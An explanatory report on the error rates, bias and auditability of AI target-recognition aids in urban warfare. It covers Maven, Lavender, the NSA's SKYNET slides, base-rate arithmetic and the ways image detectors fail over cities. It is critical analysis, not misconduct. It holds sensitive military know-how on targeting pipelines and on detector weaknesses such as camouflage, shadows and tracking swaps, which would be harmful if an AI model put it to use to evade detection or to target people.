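# Error, bias and auditability of AI target-recognition aids in urban military operations

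## What target-recognition aids do and where they enter a decision to attack

Armed forces collect far more imagery, radio traffic and text than their staffs can review, and they increasingly use software to search it for targets. A target-recognition aid is software that detects, classifies or recommends possible targets for people to decide on. It does not itself release a weapon. These aids are one type of AI-enabled decision support system. Other types help with supply planning, maintenance and wargaming.

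Militaries have used computers in targeting for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe older tools that follow written rules and always return the same output for the same input, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer aids use machine learning. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal settings until its outputs fit many examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An officer can check the range formula by hand, but a learned model that marks a vehicle as hostile has no such formula, so any check has to rely on testing, other evidence and the people who review the output.

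### One possible target, from sensor to strike

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as an entity or object "considered for possible engagement or other actions". Something becomes a target in this sense when a staff starts to consider it, well before anyone has established that the law permits an attack.

Military doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. They add that in practice the phases overlap and loop back. To see the finer steps, suppose a covered truck is parked in the courtyard of an apartment block in a city at war.

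The process begins with collecting drone video, satellite imagery, and phone and radio signals from the district. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed its targeting platform from 179 data sources in 2024. It also cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Software therefore screens much of the material first, and a person may never see what it doesn't select.

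Detection means finding that something is there. A vision model might draw a box around a patch of pixels in an image of a courtyard. Classification says what kind of thing it is, perhaps "truck" or "rocket launcher". The model gives each label a score, and the screen shows the boxes whose score passes a chosen threshold. Identification establishes that this is the particular truck from which a crew fired rockets the night before. An image alone seldom establishes this, so analysts combine it with other evidence, such as an earlier track of the vehicle or a phone that travelled with it, and software now does some of this too.

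Someone then nominates the truck for a list of targets. Blanchard and Bruun report that aids are already used at this step to generate lists by matching data on one person's habits with data on known suspects. Intelligence staff then vet the target by asking how old the images are, whether the sources are independent and who else uses the courtyard. They also check the location against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The force commander issues this list under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting. During vetting, the American platform lets staff confirm or correct the model's labels, and its language-model tools analyse documents that users load.

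Before approval, the staff also choose a weapon and estimate the harm around the target. Vendors offer software for this work. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American startup that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose the munition. A military lawyer checks the proposed attack against the law and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may shoot, and gives advice. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the attack. Under *JP 3-60*, the most sensitive targets are referred to the president or the secretary of defense.

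CSIS describes public demonstrations of the Pentagon's platform in which a user selects a detection, compares the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers took time, but each may also have shown the detection to another person who could question it. If so, removing the transfers also removes an unplanned check.

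During the strike, tracking software keeps the truck's position current. Damage assessment follows and feeds the next round of targeting. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the American platform can go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Errors carry over into the next round as well. In Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warn that a small fault in one algorithm's recommendation skews the next algorithm that takes it as input, until nobody can trace the source of the error. If the model mislabelled the truck at the start, every later step relies on that label unless somebody goes back to the footage.

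The time available for these steps depends on when the force finds the truck. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan or the tasking order for aircraft. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that, as well as planned targets whose circumstances have changed. According to the Air Force publication, the two categories should not be equated with fixed and mobile targets. A parked truck that a drone spots this afternoon is a dynamic target, while a moving truck may already be in tomorrow's plan. Outdated information is the likelier problem in a planned attack, and haste is the likelier problem in a dynamic one, because collection, vetting and approval may have to be finished before the truck drives off.

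### Four kinds of aid

Detectors learn from labelled images, and their output, which consists of a box, a label and a score, describes an object's appearance. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with software of this kind, which sorted drone footage from the Middle East.

Systems that score people use records such as call patterns, social-media links and frequent changes of address to rank them by how likely they are to pose a threat. The best-known case is Israel's Lavender, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A change of address is a proxy, a measurable sign used in place of direct evidence that someone poses a threat. It can mislead because many people who pose no threat also move during a war.

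A system's recommendation to attack a building depends on an inference about what happens inside, because a flat that serves as a command post can look exactly like the flat next door. According to the same account, Israel's Gospel draws on drone footage, intercepted messages and data on people's movements to make such recommendations.

Platforms combine data from several sources and rank targets. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for US forces, shows many data feeds on one shared map. CSIS distinguishes it from Project Maven, the wider programme, whose detectors supply one of those feeds. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the platform first spotted objects and later came to track targets and recommend weapons. The platform's user may see a ranked result that is several inferences removed from the sensor data.

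Since late 2024 the platform has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare reports that commanders can ask the system for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. CSIS adds that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. The CSIS account draws on unpublished Palantir documents, a book of interviews and company demonstrations, one of which showed functions that were still being planned. There is therefore little public evidence of what the model does in live operations. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over limits on the model's use. According to Klare, the Pentagon has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over the role.

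### Where an aid stops and an autonomous weapon begins

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from an aid by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an aid causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The same machine can fall into either category, depending on its configuration and orders. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

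Lawyers disagree about how much protection is provided by the person between the software and the attack. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, sets out Israel's case that its AI systems only help gather intelligence, early in the development of a target, and that staff and legal advisers corroborate the result later. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that the systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace people from legally significant decisions. The two accounts disagree more about the effects of using the software at this stage than about which stage it is used in. A nomination determines which of a city's thousands of trucks anybody examines, and the examiner starts with a conclusion to confirm. Later corroboration can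 counteract this if the staff have enough time and their own evidence.

### The rules that govern the decision

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, determines whether forces may attack the truck. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack only fighters, military objectives, and civilians while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Even if the truck is a launcher, the rule of proportionality makes the attack unlawful if the expected harm to the residents and their homes would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

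The rule of precautions obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out otherwise. *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. In case of doubt, forces must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a home or a school is in civilian use. These duties fall on people, and an aid's score is one piece of evidence for a commander to weigh. An intermediate score may indicate the kind of doubt in which these presumptions apply.

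### What a city changes

An analyst can infer something from the position of a truck beside a trench line in open country, but very little from that of a truck in a courtyard between a bakery and a clinic. Mistakes also do more harm in dense areas, because a weapon that would have hit only one vehicle in a field also hits whatever is next to it. Mixed-use buildings are harder to classify. One building can hold a shop, an armed group's office and six families, and a single label for the whole structure leaves out most of what the commander has to weigh.

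Sight lines in a city are short, and a drone overhead has a view of roofs and strips of street. If one man walks under an arcade and a different man walks out at the other end, the tracking software (or a tired analyst) may treat them as one person.

People also move and buildings change use, so records go out of date. Families flee to relatives or sleep in schools, and strangers move into a fighter's former flat. Klare notes that the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026 had once been part of a military base. The remedy is to watch a place long enough to learn its routine, which soldiers call pattern-of-life analysis. Faster computing does little to speed this up because, according to the Wavell Room article, the observation takes as long as civilians take to live the pattern. Its example is the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians.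 The responsible commander said afterwards that his forces had lacked the time to develop a pattern of life, and older footage would have shown the city before the Taliban takeover.

### How far use has spread, and the case for the aids

In May 2025 the Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the system is in every US combatant command, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units. Many of these users do not work on targeting. Marines, for example, now file their situation reports through Maven, as Terrill (2026) notes in *US Marine Corps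 makes Maven available service-wide*.

Defense officials told Terrill's outlet that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He did not say how many of those the software had proposed and how many were already on lists people had drawn up.

Supporters argue mainly that these aids help staffs handle large volumes of information quickly. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If software gathers the data, people could use the time saved to exercise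 judgement or to process more targets. The tempo of operations in Iran suggests that at least some of that time went to processing more targets.

Some also claim that the aids protect civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises the argument that faster processing and better pattern recognition should reduce human error and improve compliance with the law. The ICRC conditionally accepts that quicker and wider collection of information about where civilians are could help commanders reduce the danger to them. Stewart and Hinds attach the condition that staff cross-check any output against several sources. They also doubt that time saved early in the process will lead to more patience at the end. Field evidence is scarce, and some of it counts against the claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use in Somalia and found no sign that the technology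 had reduced civilian harm.

CSIS asserts that the platform speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it supports this with measures of output (staff numbers, targets struck and data sources joined). A cell of 20 people that matches the pace of 2,000 may make fewer or more mistakes per target. Finding out would require a count of the civilians and civilian objects that the software wrongly marked as targets.

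## What error rates mean when nearly everyone in view is a civilian

The number of civilians an aid wrongly marks means little unless we know how many people it examined and how many of them were fighters. Suppose an aid either flags a person as a fighter or doesn't. It can flag a fighter (a true positive), miss a fighter (a false negative), flag a civilian (a false positive) or leave a civilian unflagged (a true negative). The same four outcomes apply to trucks and buildings.

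Sensitivity is the share of fighters whom the aid flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of civilians whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters, and the base rate is the share of fighters among everyone examined. Much of this vocabulary comes from medicine, where writers call precision the positive predictive value. They usually quote specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test clears, instead of the false-positive rate. A specificity of 95 per cent means a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

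An engineer can measure sensitivity on fighters alone and the false-positive rate on civilians alone, so neither figure depends directly on how many of each live in a place. Precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, does depend on those numbers. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the less sure a doctor can be that a positive result really indicates it. Likewise, a commander looking at a name on a screen needs to know the precision, and no developer can supply that figure without knowing something about the place where the commander will use the aid.

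### A district of 100,000 adults

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 1,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 1 per cent. An aid with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent examines every adult. These figures are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Everyone | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

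The aid flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters. It also flags 4,950 civilians, because its 5 per cent error rate applies to 99,000 of them. Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged are fighters, so the precision is about 15 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any combination of rates:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Here the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The aid is 18 times as likely to flag any given fighter as any given civilian (90 divided by 5), but the district has 99 civilians for each fighter. The flagged group therefore contains 18 fighters for every 99 civilians, or two for every 11.

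Even if the aid found every fighter, precision would rise only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent, because the aid would then flag only 990 civilians. For nine in ten flagged people to be fighters, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, so that the aid flagged 99 civilians alongside the 900 fighters. These figures describe the aid's output before human reviewers remove any errors.

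People tend to get this kind of problem wrong when they see it in percentages. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, gave management students and experienced executives four business problems of this kind. Correct answers were almost twice as common when the problems gave counts instead of percentages. Similar help also improves intelligence analysts' judgments, according to *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*. A commander is thus more likely to understand a briefing that gives "900 fighters and 4,950 civilians" than one that gives a rate of 5 per cent.

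### Ninety per cent of what?

Accuracy, in the textbook sense, is the share of all answers that are right. The aid in the district is right about 94,950 people out of 100,000, so it is 95 per cent accurate even though most of the people it flags are civilians. An aid that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate. *Facial recognition*, an essay on cameras in British shops, points out that if one visit in 10,000 involves shoplifting, a system that never recognises a shoplifter is 99.99 per cent accurate. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinical laboratories, lists "accuracy" in this sense as a deprecated term.

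A vendor who advertises a "90 per cent accurate" aid might mean that it finds 90 per cent of fighters, which does not determine how many civilians it flags. The vendor might instead mean that it is right about 90 per cent of civilians, so it wrongly flags 9,900 of them in the district. Or the vendor could mean that 90 per cent of the names on its list are correct, so a list with 900 fighters also contains 100 civilians. The aid flags 99 times as many civilians under the second reading as under the third.

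Careful writers also confuse these two measures. Wolf's (2025) legal study, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which an aid wrongly classifies non-targets as targets, but later illustrates it with a system in which "two out of ten potential targets classified are false positives", which is a share of the people flagged. In the district, a 20 per cent rate would mean 19,800 flagged civilians under the definition but 225 under the illustration, if the aid still finds 900 fighters. Press reports of a 10 per cent error in Israel's Lavender are similarly ambiguous. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* calls it a false positive rate, while RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* calls it a misidentification rate.

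Even when precision is high and correctly stated, the number of civilians in danger also depends on the length of the target list. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, argues on the ICRC's blog that these systems can propose targets so quickly that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk. Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets for 38 days in Iran. At 99 per cent precision, a list of that length would contain 130 mistakes.

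### When headquarters asks for more names

To cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and still find 900 fighters, a force needs a better aid. If it only raises the score threshold on its current aid, it flags fewer civilians but misses more fighters. The next table shows this trade-off for the aid in the district, with the added assumption that fighters' and civilians' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

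| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 435 | 99 | 81% |
| Strict | 726 | 990 | 42% |
| As in the example | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Loose | 950 | 9,900 | 9% |

Suppose a staff starts at the very strict setting with 534 names, and headquarters asks for three times as many. The staff moves to the strict setting, which produces 1,716 names. Of the 1,182 people added, 291 are fighters and 891 are civilians. If headquarters asks again and the staff moves to the setting in the example, the list gains 174 fighters and 3,960 civilians, or about 23 civilians for each fighter. Moving to the loose setting adds another 50 fighters and 4,950 civilians. Only one in a hundred of these additions is a fighter, the same proportion as if the staff had picked people at random from the district. Precision calculated over the whole list overstates the share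 of fighters among the latest additions.

Wolf argues that a commander must put numbers on this dilemma. In his example, 99 per cent of people who show all of a set of suspicious features are fighters, but only half of all fighters show the full set. A commander who accepts a 90 per cent match finds more fighters but also marks more civilians as fighters. The force, rather than the software, makes this choice through its orders. An article from IEMed (2025), a Barcelona institute that studies the Mediterranean, argues that a military's operating procedures ultimately determine the effect of any AI system it uses.

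The fighting also lowers precision. If half of the district's fighters die or leave and the civilians stay, the aid flags 450 fighters and still flags 4,950 civilians, with no change to its software or settings. Precision drops to 8 per cent. Staff who respond to the shortage of targets by loosening the threshold lower precision further.

### What a score of 0.9 means

An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, so that about 90 per cent of the people who score 0.9 are fighters. A model can be poorly calibrated, with scores that are much too high throughout, and still rank people in a sensible order. The ranking systems that Wood and colleagues describe flag the highest scores for possible lethal action, but some people will score highest even in a district with no fighters.

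Training an aid on a population unlike the one it will be used on can inflate its scores. Suppose the developers, short of examples of fighters, build a training set with equal numbers of fighters and civilians. Among people in that set who score 0.9, there are nine fighters for every civilian. In the district, civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so the same score corresponds to nine fighters for every 99 civilians, and the chance that a person with that score is a fighter is about 8 per cent. A person would need a score of about 0.999 to have a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter.

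Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but armed groups don't publish how many members they have. If developers correct the scores for 1,000 fighters and the district holds only 500, a person with a corrected score of 0.9 has about an 82 per cent chance of being a fighter. This error is tolerable compared with the uncorrected one, but a commander would want to know about it.

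The base rate also varies from street to street. Suppose 800 of the fighters live in the northern half of the district and 200 in the southern half, with 50,000 adults in each. The aid from the first table then has a precision of 23 per cent in the north and 7 per cent in the south, although its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both. *Fairness and Fallacy*, a chapter on predicting crime, explains why no redesign can equalise both precision and error rates. When two groups have different base rates, a classification that is equally predictive for both must make different kinds of errors in each.

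Checking calibration requires knowing who the flagged people really were, which wartime records seldom show. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". When outcomes are recorded this way, nobody can tell whether identifications scored at 0.9 were correct 90% of the time.

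### SKYNET: 55 million phones

Governments rarely disclose error rates for systems that score a whole population. One set became public in May 2015, when The Intercept (2015) published two US National Security Agency (NSA) presentations that Edward Snowden had leaked. They describe SKYNET, a programme that searched phone records from Pakistan for people whose movements and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda's couriers. It used metadata (the times, places and parties of calls), not what anyone said.

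The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 on courier detection. The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held one back, trained a model on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, and tested whether the model could pick out the seventh. They repeated this until each of the seven had been held back once. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

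Their first detector measured how closely a phone's use resembled that of the average courier. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the random phones. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18 per cent. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

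The analysts ran their models on about 55 million phones, so even these low rates produce many false positives. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated about 99,000 at a rate of 0.18 per cent. The lower rate, 0.008 per cent, still gives 4,400. The slides don't estimate the number of couriers, so one can't calculate precision, the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers. But one can calculate how many courier phones the data would have to contain for that share to be half. If the models found half of the couriers, the data would need 198,000 courier phones at the higher rate and 8,800 at the lower.

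The rates are uncertain because they rest on small counts. With only seven known couriers, detecting one phone more or fewer changes the sensitivity by 14 percentage points. On the 100,000 phones in the smaller test, a rate of 0.008 per cent is eight false alarms. The same slides also report how close to the top of its ranking a model places the held-back courier, and this measure got slightly worse after the analysts added the extra training data.

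In the full run, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap shows that the model found more than noise, but a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier, and the agency may have chosen some of those phones for the same travel habits that the model looked for. The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. He was already on a US watch list as a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. If the watch list was wrong about him, the model was wrong too, and its result didn't confirm the listing.

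Critics and defenders disagree about whether such scores ever led to a strike. The Intercept noted that the US often identifies drone targets partly from metadata, and quoted Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying "we kill people based on metadata". According to Just Security, the data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the method in Ars Technica, and Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned in reply whether and how SKYNET's output was used in targeting decisions. Just Security considers it unlikely that officials let the programme choose targets alone, and more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources available to analysts and commanders.

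The other presentation The Intercept published fits this view. It lists the courier models beside other signs, such as frequent SIM card changes and airport visits, and has a person evaluate and prioritise the results. Zaidan still held his post in 2015, three years after the slides. The NSA's analysts had called their findings preliminary, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. The leaked slides document an experiment and its error rates, but they don't connect a score to anyone's death.

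### Does it help to search a smaller group?

Defenders of these aids can fairly object that a military staff starts with people already under suspicion, among whom fighters are much more common, rather than running the aid over a whole city and bombing whatever it flags. Israel's military made a related argument. According to *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), it described its own system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that the database was a list of people eligible for attack.

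A higher base rate improves precision. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for makers of medical tests, gives the example of a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Its precision is 82 per cent where half of the patients have the disease and 19 per cent where one in twenty does. Suppose that informants and captured documents narrow the district's 100,000 adults down to 4,000, of whom 800 are fighters. The aid, with its original error rates, flags 720 fighters and 160 civilians. Precision rises from 15 to 82 per cent, but the aid misses 180 fighters whom it would have flagged in a search of the whole district.

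Most of that improvement comes from the informants and documents. They kept 80 per cent of the fighters and only about 3 per cent of the civilians, which makes them better than the aid at telling the two apart. With poorer sources, the narrowed group might contain the same 800 fighters but 20,000 civilians. The aid would then flag 1,000 of those civilians, and its precision would be 42 per cent.

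The calculation also assumes that the aid still flags only 5 per cent of the civilians in the smaller group. It will probably flag more, because civilians who come under suspicion tend to resemble fighters. They may be relatives who call fighters, shopkeepers who serve them or journalists who interview them. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Simulations in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* show that a test designed for screening the general population has lower specificity and higher sensitivity among people at high risk. If the aid flags 20 per cent of the 3,200 civilians under suspicion, or 640 people, precision is 53 per cent. Raising the sensitivity to 95 per cent adds only one percentage point.

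The NSA's analysts had a similar problem. In early experiments, their first detector had an equal error rate of between 10 and 20 per cent, meaning that it could be set to miss that share of couriers while wrongly flagging the same share of other people. According to the copy of the slides held by the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, it did much worse when the comparison phones were ones seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, which were harder to tell from couriers' phones.

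Narrowing the search to people already under suspicion may gain nothing if that suspicion and the aid's score rest on the same evidence. A civilian who came under suspicion because a cousin in an armed group kept phoning him will get a high score from an aid that counts such calls. In the extreme case, the aid flags all 4,000 suspects, and precision stays at 20 per cent, the same as without the aid. The case for narrowing the search is strongest where the earlier evidence is of a different kind, such as an informant's report rather than phone records, and where testers have measured the false-positive rate on civilians who were themselves under suspicion. A rate measured on random residents will usually be too low for this group.

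## Detecting people, vehicles and buildings in images of a city

An aid that searches images starts with pixels and has to separate one object from the next before it can label any of them, whereas an aid that scores phone records starts with a list of phones. The image aid's error rates therefore depend on what the camera captured and on the images developers used to train it, and cities cause problems with both.

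### From a frame to boxes, labels and scores

Suppose a drone circles over the courtyard with the covered truck. Its camera sends perhaps 30 frames a second. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The software usually cuts a large frame into tiles, because shrinking the whole frame would erase small objects.

The model runs each tile through many layers of arithmetic. In a typical design, the early layers pick up edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or the outline of a cab. The last layers propose boxes, often thousands, and score each box for every label on a fixed list. The software then discards the boxes whose best score falls below the threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same truck, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes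 any others that overlap it heavily. This last step can miss people in a crowd, because the boxes around two women standing shoulder to shoulder overlap, and the software may delete one as a duplicate.

The model can correctly identify only the kinds of object on its list of labels. If the developers included "truck" and "rocket launcher" but not "water tanker", the model will either label a water tanker as a truck or a rocket launcher, or fail to detect it.

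A simple detector processes each frame separately, so it may find a man in one frame and lose him in the next. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, says that when the first algorithms reached US forces in Somalia, their marks flickered on and off and appeared on everything in view. The analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. The Maven team also had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or with a filled blob, which could hide whatever the person was carrying on his shoulder.

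### When testers count a box as correct

To test a detector, people first draw and label boxes by hand on a set of images. Testers then compare the model's boxes with these, usually by a measure called intersection over union:

intersection over union = area the two boxes share ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Intersection over union measures how closely a predicted box matches the reference box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Many tests accept a predicted box if this value is at least 0.5 and the label is right.

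Under this rule, the same error in position lowers the score more for small objects. Suppose a truck fills a labelled box of 40 by 20 pixels, and the model's box is the right size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The boxes share 684 of the 916 pixels they cover, which gives 0.75, and the truck counts as found. For a person in a box of 6 by 6 pixels, the same offset leaves 16 shared pixels out of 56, or 0.29. The test records a missed person and a false alarm, although the model's box would have led an analyst to the right spot. A benchmark can therefore understate how useful a detector is for small objects.

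A test score can also overstate how often the detector is right, because testers compare its output with an annotator's labels, which may be wrong. If the annotator labelled a water tanker as a launcher, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

Developers usually report average precision. They lower the score threshold for the model's boxes step by step, record the precision at each new level of sensitivity, and average those values. They often average the result again over all labels. COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95.

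A unit in the field uses a detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same average precision can perform very differently at that threshold. Suppose a test set contains 100 launchers. Detector A finds the first 50 with no false alarms, but its precision drops to 20 per cent if it has to find more. Detector B has a precision of 60 per cent at every level. Both have an average precision of 0.6. A staff that needs 50 launchers gets no false alarms from A and about 33 from B. If it needs all 100, it gets 400 false alarms from A and 67 from B.

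Targets are also much more common in benchmark collections than in most drone footage, and their low base rate in the footage reduces precision, as it does in a search for fighters. A detector might have a precision of 90 per cent on test images that each show a launcher. Over a city where one image in 1,000 shows a launcher, its precision would fall to about 1 per cent if it drew false boxes at the same rate per image.

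Average precision also does not give the false-positive rate, which requires a count of all the civilian objects examined. A detector examines every patch of every frame, including bare road, so there is no obvious total to divide by. Engineers instead count false alarms per image, per hour of video or per square kilometre. A commander would do better to ask for one of these measures, taken at the threshold the unit uses and on footage of similar streets.

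### What goes wrong over a city

Many detection errors occur because an object covers too few pixels. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a car covers about 15 by 6 pixels and a person seen from above about two by one. In a drone image at 5 centimetres per pixel, the same person covers about ten by six. At that resolution, a rifle appears as a line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, as does a crutch or a length of pipe. Zooming in shows more detail but narrows the view. A camera 4,000 pixels wide covers 200 metres of street at 5 centimetres per pixel but only 40 metres at 1 centimetre, so a child walking towards the truck being viewed may be outside the frame.

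Awnings, trees and balconies hide parts of objects, so the model may have to label a truck from its rear third alone. People indoors never appear in the image. A courtyard can look empty while the stairwell beside it is full of people, so a staff that estimates civilian harm from the number of people detected will count too few.

Tall buildings keep streets in shade for much of the day, and a dark coat on dark asphalt has little contrast. Seen from overhead when the sun is low, a person's shadow can be larger than the person, and the model may put its box around the shadow instead. Infrared cameras work without sunlight, but walls and car roofs that have warmed up all day can be close to body temperature in the evening, which makes people near them hard to distinguish.

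Rooftop water tanks, satellite dishes and pipes can all cause false alarms, as can the carts and canopies that crowd market streets. Maven's early algorithms made mistakes even with simpler scenery. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, recounts that they labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees as people and rocks as buildings. Adversaries also make detection harder by hiding and disguising what they own. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because of camouflage.

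The angle of view changes as a drone circles. In narrow streets the camera often has to point almost straight down, because buildings block any shallower view. A launcher's tubes may be obvious from the side, but from above the vehicle may look like a plain rectangle. A model trained on images of launchers taken mostly from one angle has learned little that helps it recognize them from another.

Bombing then changes the scene. Collapsed floors produce edges and textures that images of intact streets don't contain, and a model can mistake a burnt-out car for a working one. In Ukraine, according to the same review, Maven's algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Families often go on living in damaged buildings, which a model trained on intact housing may no longer label as homes.

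Even a perfect image of a dual-use object does not show whether it is being used for military purposes. A pickup may carry fighters or vegetables, and an excavator may be digging a tunnel or recovering bodies. A model can correctly label both vehicles every time without determining how they are being used. Developers who train it on a label such as "military vehicle" are training it to infer use from appearance. That inference is reasonable for a tank, but for a pickup it is little more accurate than relying on the base rate.

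The last difficulty is tracking one person over time. Tracking software predicts where each box should be in the next frame and links it to the best match there. When two men pass close to each other, or one disappears behind a bus, the software may swap their identities. Flickering detections make swaps more likely because they leave gaps that the tracker has to bridge. Suppose a swap happens in one crossing out of a hundred, and the man under observation passes 100 people on a market street. The chance that the track has stayed with him throughout is 0.99^100, about 37 per cent. Even after a swap, the screen still shows one unbroken line, for example from a weapons store to an apartment block.

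More frames don't necessarily fix these problems. If the model labels a water tank as a launcher in 300 consecutive frames, it is repeating one mistake, since the frames show almost the same picture. A second look from another angle or at another time of day is more useful than ten more seconds of the same video.

### Models in unfamiliar places

A model's measured accuracy applies only to the kind of images it was tested on. Domain shift is a difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and those it processes in use. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting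 angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

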